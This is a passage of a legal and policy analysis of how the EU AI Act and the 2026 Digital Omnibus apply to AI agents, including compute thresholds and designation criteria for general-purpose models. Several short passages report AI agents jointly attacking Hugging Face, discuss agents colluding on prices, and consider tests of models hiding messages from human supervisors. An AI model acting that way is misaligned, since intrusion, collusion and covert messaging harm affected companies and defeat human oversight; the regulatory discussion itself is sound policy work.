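Hacker and Holweg argue that oversight should shift to "the orchestration layer", the part of a product that coordinates several agents. This layer divides a large task into smaller ones, assigns them to suitable agents, maintains a shared memory, resolves conflicts between the agents' results and pauses when a person needs to approve a step. Companies build products this way because narrower agents are cheaper to build, test and deploy.

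Hacker and Holweg want the Act to regulate agents as AI systems with distinct obligations. They also propose changing contract law by adding a "traffic light" system, which would require different levels of authorisation depending on the risk of the task, and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent.

A company that coordinates agents is practical to regulate because it can keep records of their instructions and stop the whole group. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had acted together in the July attack on Hugging Face. The attack only partly supports the case for new legislation, because all the agents belonged to one developer.

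Duties on coordinators might not always require a new law. If a company sells several agents and the software that coordinates them as one product, the Commission could explain in guidelines that the product counts as a single AI system. Distinct obligations for products that are not high-risk would require amending the Act. Coordinators would also need better methods for assessing impacts. Nannini and colleagues found that the international standard for AI impact assessments has no procedure for tracing the people affected when one agent delegates work to others, so the assessment may leave them out.

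The purchasing agents share a data feed but have no coordinator. A traffic-light system would probably have let their orders through too, since each one was routine. To cover this case, legislators would have to impose duties on companies that run something agents share, such as a data feed, a marketplace or a communication protocol. Such a law would be much broader and would apply to some companies that neither make nor use AI.

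### What a new law would have to contain

A law on interactions among agents would first have to put duties on a new kind of party, such as a company that runs a shared feed or marketplace. The Commission cannot easily do this by delegated act, because delegated acts can change only the non-essential parts of a law, and it is hard to argue that who must obey the law is non-essential.

The EU has done something similar in finance. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, a separate regulation that has applied since January 2025, covers banks and insurers as well as the technology companies they depend on. According to Nannini and colleagues, European supervisors published their first list of "critical" technology providers in November 2025, after considering each company's systemic role and how easily customers could replace it. An AI law could use similar criteria to select the feeds and platforms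 that the most agents depend on.

New legislation would also need to require companies to report interconnections, meaning the models, feeds and outside agents their agents rely on. Nannini and colleagues already advise providers to compile a full inventory of each agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. If providers had to submit part of that inventory, an authority could combine the entries and discover, for example, that 20,000 agents read the same feed. The Commission can encourage such reporting through guidelines or a code, but neither can make it compulsory. The reports would have drawbacks, since they could reveal commercial relationships and would go out of date whenever an agent started using a new tool.

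Finally, an authority would need the power to act on many agents at once. Authorities can already order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system, but in the purchasing case, an order against one provider would leave the other seven providers' agents buying. A more useful power would let the authority pause every agent that relies on a suspect feed. Because a pause would affect companies that had followed every rule, legislators would have to define what counts as an emergency, limit how long the pause could last and give companies a way to challenge it.

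Some American states have used a simpler way to change who bears the legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act attach heavier duties to large developers instead of particular models or systems. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this may miss capable agents from smaller companies. This approach would not solve the problem of interactions either, because even a large developer does not see how its rivals' agents behave.

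Existing EU laws on product safety and cybersecurity offer little help with the purchasing agents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the General Product Safety Regulation probably does not cover pure software, while the Cyber Resilience Act covers software but only for cybersecurity. If an agent is neither high-risk nor part of a physical product, no general EU safety law requires its provider to ensure before release that it will not harm people in normal operation.

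Other scholars doubt that new rules are the best response. Desai and Riedl (2026) look to computer science for solutions to the legal problems agents raise. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, they contend that the technical infrastructure connecting developers and agents already constrains the agents, arguably more strongly than the law constrains people who act for others. Their argument is not about the EU AI Act, and it is more reassuring when one developer controls all the agents than when eight companies built them.

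Gardhouse and colleagues' call for more capacity is a harder objection to answer, because enforcing a new law would require that capacity too. The AI Office reportedly had 125 staff across six units in late 2025, while the experts who led drafting of the code of practice wanted 200 people to implement the Act. METR had 30 staff for the much narrower job of evaluating leading models, mostly for risks from agents. A register of connections between agents would need staff to analyse it continuously. Without them, the authority would probably learn about the purchasing rush only after the orders had gone through.

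## The view that burdens should be cut before duties are added

Many European companies question whether anyone can comply with the Act's existing duties. They argue that before adding new duties, lawmakers should simplify the existing ones, complete the standards they depend on and set up the authorities they require. This view has changed the Act more than any proposal to regulate agents has, because it led to the Digital Omnibus on AI.

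### The case for simplification

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the economic argument in his September 2024 report for the Commission, *The Future of European Competitiveness*. He argued that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in new technology, partly because complicated and overlapping rules held back innovative companies.

Business leaders applied this argument to the AI Act in July 2025. Representatives of more than 45 organisations, including the chip-equipment maker ASML, Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked Commission president Ursula von der Leyen for a two-year delay, according to Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Airbus, Mistral Ask EU to Delay Start of AI Act Rules* (2025). The Sun's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* reports that the request covered the duties for GPAI models, due that August, and the high-risk duties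 due a year later. Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz also signed the letter, which warned that the rules would hurt AI developers and any industry that needs to use AI on a large scale. Silicon Canals quotes the letter's request that the EU put "regulatory quality over speed".

The practical argument concerns timing. The Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms, and harmonised standards are supposed to turn them into technical solutions that companies can apply. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply. But the standards were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for independent testing. In recital 2 of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union say these delays made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission had said in June 2025 that it was open to a pause if the compliance tools were not ready,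 according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025).

By the same reasoning, new duties for groups of agents look premature. Nannini and colleagues found no published tools for evaluating drift among several agents, so a duty to control it would hold companies to a requirement that nobody can yet measure. Companies would have to pay for assessments without knowing whether the agents were any safer.

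Late standards are a better reason to postpone a duty than to abolish it, since the problem disappears once the standards exist. They are also no reason to avoid adding duties for the purchasing agents, which have hardly any to postpone. Postponement also rewards public authorities for delay, because governments that were slow to set up their supervisors helped create the grounds for it. Recital 40 of the Omnibus partly addresses this by stating that the Commission should have its supporting measures ready in time.

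### The reply from civil society and data protection authorities

When the Commission's plans appeared in November 2025, European Digital Rights, a network of civil-society groups, called them a major rollback of digital protections. Its criticism covered a wider package that also proposed changes to data protection law.

Two public bodies examined the AI proposal in more detail: the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), adopted on 20 January, supports less paperwork as long as people's fundamental rights remain equally well protected. The two bodies point out that legislators had already reduced burdens while drafting the Act. For example, Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses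 no significant risk.

The Commission also wanted to stop requiring providers to register the systems they had exempted in this way. It estimated that this would save at most 1,485 companies €100 each, or €148,500 a year in total. The EDPB and EDPS considered the saving negligible compared with the loss of accountability. The register shows buyers and authorities why a provider thinks its system is harmless, and without it providers would be tempted to claim the exemption without much thought. This matters for products such as an agent that sorts job applications, because a small extension of its tasks could have it selecting candidates.

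The joint opinion also questions whether company size is a good basis for lighter duties. Because AI systems are autonomous and easy to scale up, a provider's headcount may be a poor guide to the harm its product can do. The concern applies well to agents, since a company with a dozen employees could supply one to thousands of businesses.

Elsewhere the two bodies observe that no list of high-risk systems can be exhaustive, so a system outside the list can still harm people. Critics who want new legislation on agents could cite this, although the opinion discusses only individual systems and not interactions between them.

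The EDPB and EDPS accepted that some of the reasons for the delay were at least partly objective and not entirely within the Commission's control. But they worried about leaving people unprotected while the technology was changing so fast, and asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as those on transparency.

### From proposal to law

Parliament adopted its amendments to the Commission's proposal on 26 March 2026, according to a note in its final position (European Parliament, 2026). Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April, but according to Mondaq, a dispute over Annex I, the list of product laws, delayed them. They reached a provisional agreement in May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June.

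The Official Journal published the AI Omnibus on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The regulation entered into force six days before the high-risk duties for Annex III uses would have begun to apply.

On several points, the final law is closer to the joint opinion than the proposal was:

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Joint opinion | Final law |
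|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | Six or twelve months after the Commission confirms that support is ready, with two latest dates | A movable deadline might undermine legal certainty | The two latest dates become fixed dates |
| Registration of exempted Annex III systems | Abolish it | Keep it | Providers must still register, but with less information |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Governments and the Commission encourage it | Companies should keep their own duty | Companies must support it but need not guarantee a particular level |
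| Use of sensitive personal data to correct bias | Allowed where necessary | Allow it only where strictly necessary | Allowed only where strictly necessary |

The first row matters most for the Commission's discretion. Under its proposal, the Commission could have brought the high-risk duties into force earlier by confirming that the standards were ready. With fixed dates, it would need another amendment to start those duties sooner, even after a serious accident involving high-risk agents in early 2027.

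### Where the Omnibus reduced or postponed duties

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III uses by sixteen months, to December 2027, and those for products under Annex I by a year, to August 2028. The companies that signed the letter therefore got most of the delay they wanted for high-risk systems, but the duties for GPAI models stayed on schedule.

The new dates also have a less visible effect on systems already on the market. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system put on the market before those dates is exempt from most of the Act until its design changes significantly. Recital 39 explains that one unit is enough. If a provider lawfully sells a single copy of a recruitment agent in November 2027, it can sell thousands of identical copies in 2028 without meeting the high-risk requirements. It is also doubtful whether an agent's design changes when accumulated memories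 alter its behaviour. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The Omnibus also makes it harder for a product component to count as high-risk. An AI system that only automates a process, improves performance or assists users is no longer a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. An agent that schedules work in a factory would normally fall outside the definition, but one that can switch off a protective barrier would fall within it.

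Article 2(13) addresses duplication. The maker of a medical device with a built-in agent, for example, has to satisfy both medical-device law and the AI Act, and may have to document the same risk twice. The Commission may use delegated acts to limit most of the duties on high-risk systems and their providers, including those on risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. It must specify in those acts which duties it will limit, for which systems and on what conditions.

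The Commission did not propose this provision. Article 2 ends at paragraph 12 in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), a marked-up version of the proposal. Paragraph 13 appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows the law as adopted. So Parliament and the Council added this task for the Commission, with a deadline one year before the affected duties begin.

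For agents, the main risk in Article 2(13) is that the Commission could remove a useful duty along with a duplicated one. A product law must offer equal protection for each duty it replaces. If it covered ordinary cybersecurity but not the errors from interaction that Article 15 addresses, the Commission could lawfully remove only the overlapping cybersecurity duty. The Commission can therefore keep the rule on interactions, but it cannot use Article 2(13) to extend that rule to agents that are not high-risk.

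The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, including rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. A warehouse robot that is high-risk under the Act would therefore be subject to similar requirements under the Machinery Regulation.

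This eases the burden on manufacturers, who will have one main rulebook to follow, but it also shows how much a delegated act can contain. Legislators let the Commission add a whole set of safety requirements as a "non-essential" matter because they had specified the products and the content in advance. The Commission has no comparable instruction for agent ecosystems.

Small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", can provide simpler technical documentation. The Commission also lost its power to approve codes of practice by implementing act. Providers that had put systems generating synthetic content on the market before 2 August 2026 received four more months to mark that content as artificial. The extension does not cover the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

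### Where it added duties

National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the Omnibus for a broad pause on AI regulation. The clearest evidence is two new prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that create realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The recitals link these bans to the Commission's existing duty to keep the list of prohibited practices under review.

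The bans depend only partly on intended purpose. A provider breaks them by selling a system meant to produce such material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Users break them only if they use a system for that purpose. The second test for providers depends on a system's capabilities and safeguards, which is close to what critics want for agents. Lawmakers could similarly ban the sale of pricing agents that foreseeably learn to collude and have no safeguards against it. The Commission could not add such a ban by itself, because none of its powers to adopt delegated acts covers the list of prohibitions.

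The Omnibus also strengthened Article 25, which governs the supply chain of high-risk systems. When another company turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share documentation, explain the system's known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating in advance that nobody may convert its system to a high-risk use. Breaching this duty, or the rule that providers of high-risk systems need written agreements with their suppliers, can now lead to fines.

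Better information about failures would help a company that builds a high-risk agent from other companies' parts, but it would not help with the purchasing agents. Even in a high-risk case, the new fines apply only to "providers and operators", so a company that supplies a data feed would probably not be fined.

### Agents built on their own maker's model

The largest addition to the Commission's own role is in Article 75. The AI Office could already supervise an AI system whose provider had also developed its GPAI model. The Omnibus makes the Office the only authority responsible for such systems and extends this responsibility to systems whose provider belongs to the same group as the company that developed the model.

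If one of the three model providers in the purchasing case started selling its own purchasing agent, the AI Office could demand documents, inspect the company's premises and order it to provide access to the agent and explain how the agent works. The Office could also make the company's promises legally binding and fine it for breaking them. If the company refused to cooperate, the Office could add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

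This arrangement would make some failures easier to investigate. If the agent misread decimal commas, the Office could trace the fault from the agent to the model within one company, whereas separate authorities would each see only part of the problem. But the Office can enforce only the duties the Act already imposes, which are few for an ordinary purchasing agent. Businesses using the agent would remain under national supervision, because the Office supervises deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group.

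Article 75 contains four exceptions to the rule for systems built on their own maker's model:

- systems related to products under Annex I, such as medical devices
- the critical-infrastructure uses in Annex III
- certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide
- systems for the administration of justice

National authorities supervise these systems instead. Recital 31 justifies the exceptions by pointing to specialised supervisors in some sectors, who know more about a power grid or a bank than the AI Office does. But a cascade among agents could be especially damaging in energy and finance, and there the Office would have to rely on cooperation with those supervisors.

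Mixed ecosystems like the one in the purchasing case fall outside Article 75 because it assigns a supervisor to each system separately, based on whether the same company built both the system and its model. If a model provider bought one of the eight system providers, and all 2,500 of that company's agents ran on the buyer's model, those agents would move to the Office's supervision even though their behaviour had not changed. The other 17,500 agents would stay with national authorities.

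The Office would still supervise some ecosystems that involve several companies. If each company's agents in a market ran on its own model, and no exception applied, the Office would supervise all the providers, even if they were competitors. It could then ask each provider which price feed its agents used and compare the answers. This would end divided supervision, but each provider would still be responsible only for its own system, and there would be no duty covering the whole group for the Office to enforce.

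Article 75 leaves unclear whether an agent that uses its maker's model for most tasks and a rival's model to check the results still counts as a system whose provider also developed the model. The EDPB and EDPS had asked legislators to specify which types of GPAI models would bring a system under the Office's exclusive control, but the final exceptions do not resolve this case.

The two bodies also feared that national authorities would be powerless if the Office chose not to act. Under the final law, a national authority with good reason to suspect an infringement can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office must announce within four months whether it will. A wait of up to four months may be adequate for a persistent violation, but it is far too slow for a buying rush that lasts one morning.

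The Office may also set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment where the systems it oversees can be tested before release. Several companies could perhaps test their agents together there and gather evidence about interactions that none could collect alone. Agents built on another company's model would generally not qualify. Small companies get priority access, although few can afford to train a leading model of their own.

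These tasks require staff. The Omnibus states that the AI Office must receive adequate resources, but it sets no amount and leaves the decision to the normal budget procedure. The Office can recover the cost of supervision and enforcement from companies that break the rules. This money may cover an investigation, but it will not fund routine monitoring of companies that comply.

### "Agentic AI" in Annex XIV

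The Omnibus mentions agents by name in the new Annex XIV, a list of codes for organisations that test high-risk systems. Before sale, some of these systems need an independent assessment by a "notified body", a testing organisation that a national authority has approved for the relevant type of AI.

The codes describe what each organisation is competent to test. AIP codes cover products, AIB codes cover biometric systems, and AIH codes cover the underlying technology. Code AIH 0401 covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". An organisation that wants to test medical devices containing agents could apply for both the medical-device code and AIH 0401.

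The code imposes no duty on the agent's provider and does not make any agent high-risk. A provider needs an independent assessment only if another part of the Act or a product law requires one. Among the Annex III uses, that requirement currently applies only to biometric systems. The purchasing agents don't need an independent assessment, so the code changes nothing for them.

The annex also does not define "Agentic AI", and its categories are hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that agents are mainly general-purpose AI systems. Systems based on GPAI models have their own code, AIH 0301, while AIH 0401 is for technologies that no other code covers. A cautious testing organisation would apply for both. The Commission can revise the list by delegated act, for example by adding a code for products made up of several agents. Such a code would help authorities check whether a testing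 organisation has the right expertise, but it would not oblige anyone to have a group of agents tested.

### The powers that remained

Legislators could have used the Omnibus to limit the Commission's ability to extend the Act, but they left the main provisions that govern it unchanged. These are Article 7 on new high-risk uses, Articles 51(3) and 52(4) on the threshold and designation criteria for models with systemic risk, and Article 112 on regular reviews.

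The Omnibus replaced the list of delegated powers in Article 97 but kept the powers under Articles 7, 51(3) and 52(4). These powers run for five years from 1 August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can revoke them at any time.

The timetable nevertheless favours simplification. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt the acts that limit duplicated duties, and by 1 August it must publish guidelines on reducing overlap with product law. It has no deadline for using its powers to add high-risk uses, adjust the threshold or update the designation criteria, so it can postpone work on agents whenever staff are short.

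## Whether new thresholds and designation criteria can reach groups of agents

Two of the powers that the Omnibus left unchanged let the Commission adjust which GPAI models count as having systemic risk. Under Article 51(3), it can amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks and indicators. Under Article 52(4), it can specify and update the criteria for designating individual models. Since most agents are not high-risk systems, these powers are the Commission's most direct way to put more duties on a company whose model drives thousands of agents. They are much better suited to dangers within one widely used model than to dangers in the connections between agents, because the Commission still has to classify each model separately.

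### From notification to designation

A GPAI model can be classified as having systemic risk in two ways. Article 51(1)(a) covers any model with high-impact capabilities. Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in point (a).

Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that computers perform on decimal numbers. This threshold was still the one from the original law on 27 July 2026, the date of the text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*.

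The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. A company can estimate the compute for a planned training run, so it can give notice before the model is finished. With the notice, the provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments unconvincing, the classification stands.

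According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), these arguments have to concern the model's capabilities. A company with a very powerful model would therefore gain little by arguing that it has few customers.

The Commission can also use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. The provider can request a reassessment after six months, but only for detailed and objective reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must publish a list of all models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

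The word "impact" makes designation the more promising route for agents, since a modest model could qualify through its effects when many businesses use it. The European Commission supports this reading in its general Q&A, where it describes systemic risks as large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact.

The definition in Article 3(65) is harder to satisfy, because it requires a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider of a popular model with modest capabilities could object that it was being told to control risks that, by definition, come from capabilities its model lacks. The Commission could reasonably answer that legislators would not have written "or an impact" if only capabilities counted, but a court would have to decide which provision prevails.

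### What the compute threshold measures

Developers can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (the word fragments it is trained on), and then by 6. The 6 stands for the operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 63% of the threshold. The model would reach the threshold with about 24 trillion tokens and the same number of parameters, or with about 111 billion parameters and the same number of tokens.

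Suppose the four models in the purchasing case have the following sizes, and 5,000 agents run on each:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^24 | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | No | No | No |
| B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| C | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
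| D | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the current threshold, 10,000 of the agents run on models whose providers have the extra duties. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would increase that number to 15,000, and raising it to 10^26 would reduce it to 5,000. All 20,000 agents read the same price feed, but no one would learn this from either change.

The Act does not add together the training compute of separate models either. Two models like B would have a combined training compute of 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, but a company can build an agent that uses both without triggering the presumption. This design is realistic. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on two OpenAI models.

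Training compute also does not measure everything that makes agents capable. Under Recital 111, it includes the computation used to improve a model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. It does not include what a customer does later, like connecting the model to a payment system, giving it a memory, letting it work on a task for hours or having it delegate to other agents. Training compute is also the same whether one copy of model B is running or 5,000.

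Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a model with systemic risk to a powerful jet engine that can go into many different products. Inspecting every engine would not stop two aircraft from colliding, and a threshold for individual models likewise leaves out risks that arise when agents built on those models interact.

### Which way the threshold should move

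Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. It does not specify whether the number should go up or down.

Better algorithms are an argument for lowering the compute threshold. If developers learn to get the same capabilities from a tenth of the compute, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP can do what used to take 10^25, and a fixed threshold will miss it. The argument for raising the threshold is that the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. As the leading developers move to 10^26 FLOP and beyond, a model that just passes 10^25 may no longer be close to the most advanced models in capability.

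Political pressure seems to favour a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the current threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

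Limited enforcement capacity is another reason to concentrate on fewer models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that wants the Commission to use its new powers early, told Soares that regulators should focus on the few providers with the most capable models. In October 2026, the Commission was already reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

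A higher threshold could, however, weaken the Act's coverage of agent ecosystems. A firm that wants an agent to reorder screws has little reason to pay for the most powerful model available. Cheaper models may therefore run a large share of routine agents, and a threshold of 10^26 would remove the extra duties from the provider of model C. A lower threshold would cover those models, but it would also cover many that hardly anyone uses for agents, so compute is a poor way to choose between them.

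### Tests of how models behave in groups

The Commission has more room to act through its power to supplement benchmarks and indicators than through the threshold. It could add a test in which many copies of a model trade with one another or share a limited resource, as in the fishery benchmark that Hammond and colleagues describe. The test would fit the structure of Article 51 because the score would belong to a single model, but it would also provide some evidence of how the model behaves in groups.

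It is difficult to decide which scores should lead to classification. An indicator under Article 51 has to identify highly capable models, but letting a fishery collapse is a failure, so a rule that classified models with poor scores might select weak ones. If good scores led to classification instead, the rule would select the models that cooperate best, and their providers could reasonably object that they had done nothing wrong.

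A test of secret coordination would fit better, because hiding a message in an ordinary exchange so that a human supervisor misses it takes skill, and the danger grows as models improve. The Commission could treat success on such a test as an indicator of high-impact capabilities. The test would help with deliberate collusion between agents, including agents that run on different companies' models if the testers combine them. It would not help with the purchasing rush, in which no agent coordinated with any other.

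The Commission has some scientific support for choosing its measures. In an early 2025 Q&A, it said that the Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, was studying what should count as a GPAI model, among other questions. The AI Office intended to draw on the results. Such research can help the Office recognise general-purpose or highly capable models, but what makes a group of agents dangerous is a separate question.

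### The criteria in Annex XIII

The Commission has to take seven criteria into account when it designates a model. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces the list, which looks like this from the perspective of agents:

| Point | Criterion | Bearing on agents |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | None directly |
| (b) | Quality or size of the training data | None directly |
| (c) | Training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy use | None directly |
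| (d) | Types of input and output | Some, since an agent may need to read a screen or produce commands for other software |
| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Strong |
| (f) | Impact on the internal market due to reach, presumed from 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Strong, but it counts businesses instead of agents |
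| (g) | Number of registered end-users | Limited, because an agent may work without one |

Point (e) is the basis for the Commission's view that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The Commission could already use it, without a delegated act, to designate a model that falls below the threshold but is unusually good at working alone. But many models can now call tools, so tool use alone will not distinguish dangerous models from the rest. "Scalability" might help if the Commission interpreted it to include how easily a customer can run thousands of copies at once, which it could specify in a delegated act.

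The purchasing case does not meet the presumption in point (f), although that point seems the natural way to deal with a model that many businesses depend on. Only 3,000 firms use the agents, and the presumption requires 10,000 registered business users. The firms are also customers of the eight system providers and may have no account with the companies that built the models. If only direct customers count as registered business users, and each model supplies two system providers, a model with two business users could power 5,000 agents.

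Even if the presumption does not apply, the Commission can use other evidence to find that a model has a high impact. It would still have to explain why a model with two registered customers has an impact on the whole EU market comparable to that of a leading model.

Counting end-users works even less well. An employee who supervises 50 agents is one user, and a purchasing agent that runs overnight may have none. As companies hand more work to agents, the number of registered users could fall while the model's effect on the market grows.

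### Three possible changes to the criteria

The most modest change would be to count businesses that use a model through other companies' products. In the purchasing case, the average model would go from two business users to 750 if each firm used agents on only one model, and each model would have 3,000 if every firm used agents on all four. Both figures are below the 10,000 threshold, so the Commission would also have to lower it or rely on other evidence. For a more popular model, the new count alone could establish the presumption.

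The Commission could instead count deployed agents. A threshold of 10,000 agents per model would cover none of the four models, and a threshold of 5,000 would cover all of them. But the Act doesn't define an agent, so it is unclear what should count as one. If each purchasing agent asked five helper agents to compare prices, the total could be 20,000 or 120,000, depending on whether the helpers were counted, and a provider near the threshold would have a reason to leave them out. A count of actions, such as orders or payments, would be harder to manipulate. It would also capture a single agent that places 10,000 orders a day, which can matter more than 10,000 agents placing one order each.

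The third possibility is to measure the share of a market's agents that depend on one model. This measures the risk of simultaneous failure most directly, because it shows how much of the market would fail if that model did. But someone has to define the market and count every agent in it, including those that use rival models.

A provider's share can also change through no action of its own. If one provider withdrew its model and its agents moved evenly to the other three models, each of those would go from 25% of the purchasing agents to about 33%. Under a 30% limit, all three would qualify for designation at once, although none of them had changed. This may be sensible, because the market would depend more on each model, but providers would find it hard to plan for.

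The purchasing rush was caused by the price feed that all the agents use. Even a perfect measure of market share would not reveal this, because no model runs more than 25% of the agents.

All three changes depend on information that the Commission does not automatically receive. The two-week notification duty applies to high-impact capabilities, including the presumption from compute. It does not apply to the criteria in Annex XIII, so a provider does not have to report reaching 10,000 agents in service. A model's reach also becomes visible only after release, when thousands of firms may already rely on it. According to Arab 48, an open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk from the extra duties. But providers that publish their models for anyone to download may never learn how many agents run on them.

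Another of the Commission's powers, in Article 53(6), could help with the lack of data. It allows the Commission to amend Annexes XI and XII, which list what GPAI providers must document for the authorities and for companies that build on their models. The Commission could try to add the provider's best estimate of how many agents use its model and in which sectors. Most providers would have to comply whatever their training compute, so this could produce information about models A and B as well as C and D. It would not cover the price feed unless a model provider happened to know about it.

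### Specifying the law or rewriting it

All these ideas must stay within Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Parliament and the Council may let the Commission supplement or amend non-essential elements of a law, but they must settle the essential elements themselves and define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power they delegate. A delegated act can therefore be unlawful because it exceeds the wording of the power or because it changes an essential element. Parliament or the Council can also block it within three months, or six if either extends the period.

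The wording of Article 52(4) constrains the Commission, allowing it to amend Annex XIII by "specifying and updating" the criteria in that annex. The Omnibus uses broader language for Annex XIV, the list of codes for testing organisations, and expressly lets the Commission add codes, withdraw them or move them to another category. An opponent of new criteria on agents could argue that legislators authorise additions expressly when they intend to allow them, and did not do so in Article 52(4).

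The Commission could fairly answer that a list of criteria nobody can extend would soon be out of date, and that "updating" would mean little if it covered only changes to existing numbers. Still, a cautious Commission would present any new measure as specifying reach or scalability, which are already in the annex, instead of adding a point (h).

The introduction to Annex XIII further limits the choice of criteria. The criteria are used to determine whether a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities. A criterion that provides no information about the model therefore does not belong in the annex, even if it would help the Commission understand a market.

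What counts as essential is less obvious. The strongest candidates are the political choices in Chapter V to regulate GPAI models, to place the duties on their providers, and to tie the heavier duties to systemic risks as defined in Article 3(65). Annex XIII covers the more technical question of how to recognise the models to which those choices apply. On this view, a delegated act may improve the method of recognition but may not change what that method is meant to identify.

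Counting businesses that use a model indirectly would easily pass this test. Legislators already decided that a model's reach among businesses matters, and the Commission would only be explaining how to measure that reach when businesses use the model through other companies. Counting agents or their actions would probably pass too. Legislators chose registered users as a sign of reach when people mostly used AI models directly, and an agent acting for a firm is a reasonable modern equivalent of a registered user.

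Market share is a doubtful criterion because, unlike a user count, it depends on what a model's competitors do as well as on how far the model has spread. Supporters could argue that dependence on a model is another form of impact. Opponents could reply that the Commission would be regulating market concentration, which is a different policy with costs for different companies, and that legislators never discussed it as a purpose of Chapter V. The criterion would be easier to defend if market share were one piece of evidence in an overall assessment than if a fixed percentage led to designation by itself.

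A criterion that applied to the ecosystem itself would almost certainly rewrite the law. If the Commission classified "any group of agents that relies on a common data source" as a systemic risk, the law would be regulating a group instead of a model. Someone would also have to bear the duties, and Chapter V places them only on model providers. The Commission could choose the owner of the feed, the eight system providers or the 3,000 firms, but each choice would impose costs that Parliament and the Council have never approved. Article 290 reserves this kind of decision for them.

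Parliament and the Council could add an instruction about groups of agents to Chapter V, much as they gave the Commission one for machinery in the Omnibus. The Commission could then work out the details by delegated act, but adding the instruction would take new legislation.

Even the safer options would probably face a legal challenge. A provider could ask the EU courts to annul its designation and argue that the criterion behind it was invalid. The Commission would then have to defend both the general rule and its application to that model. It therefore has reason to start with a model that would qualify under several existing criteria, so that the designation would not depend entirely on a disputed method of counting agents.

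### Alerts from the scientific panel

The scientific panel can help the Commission find models to designate. Under Article 90, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a GPAI model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. Article 52(4) mentions only the first kind of alert as a trigger for designation, but this has little practical effect because the Commission can always act on its own initiative.

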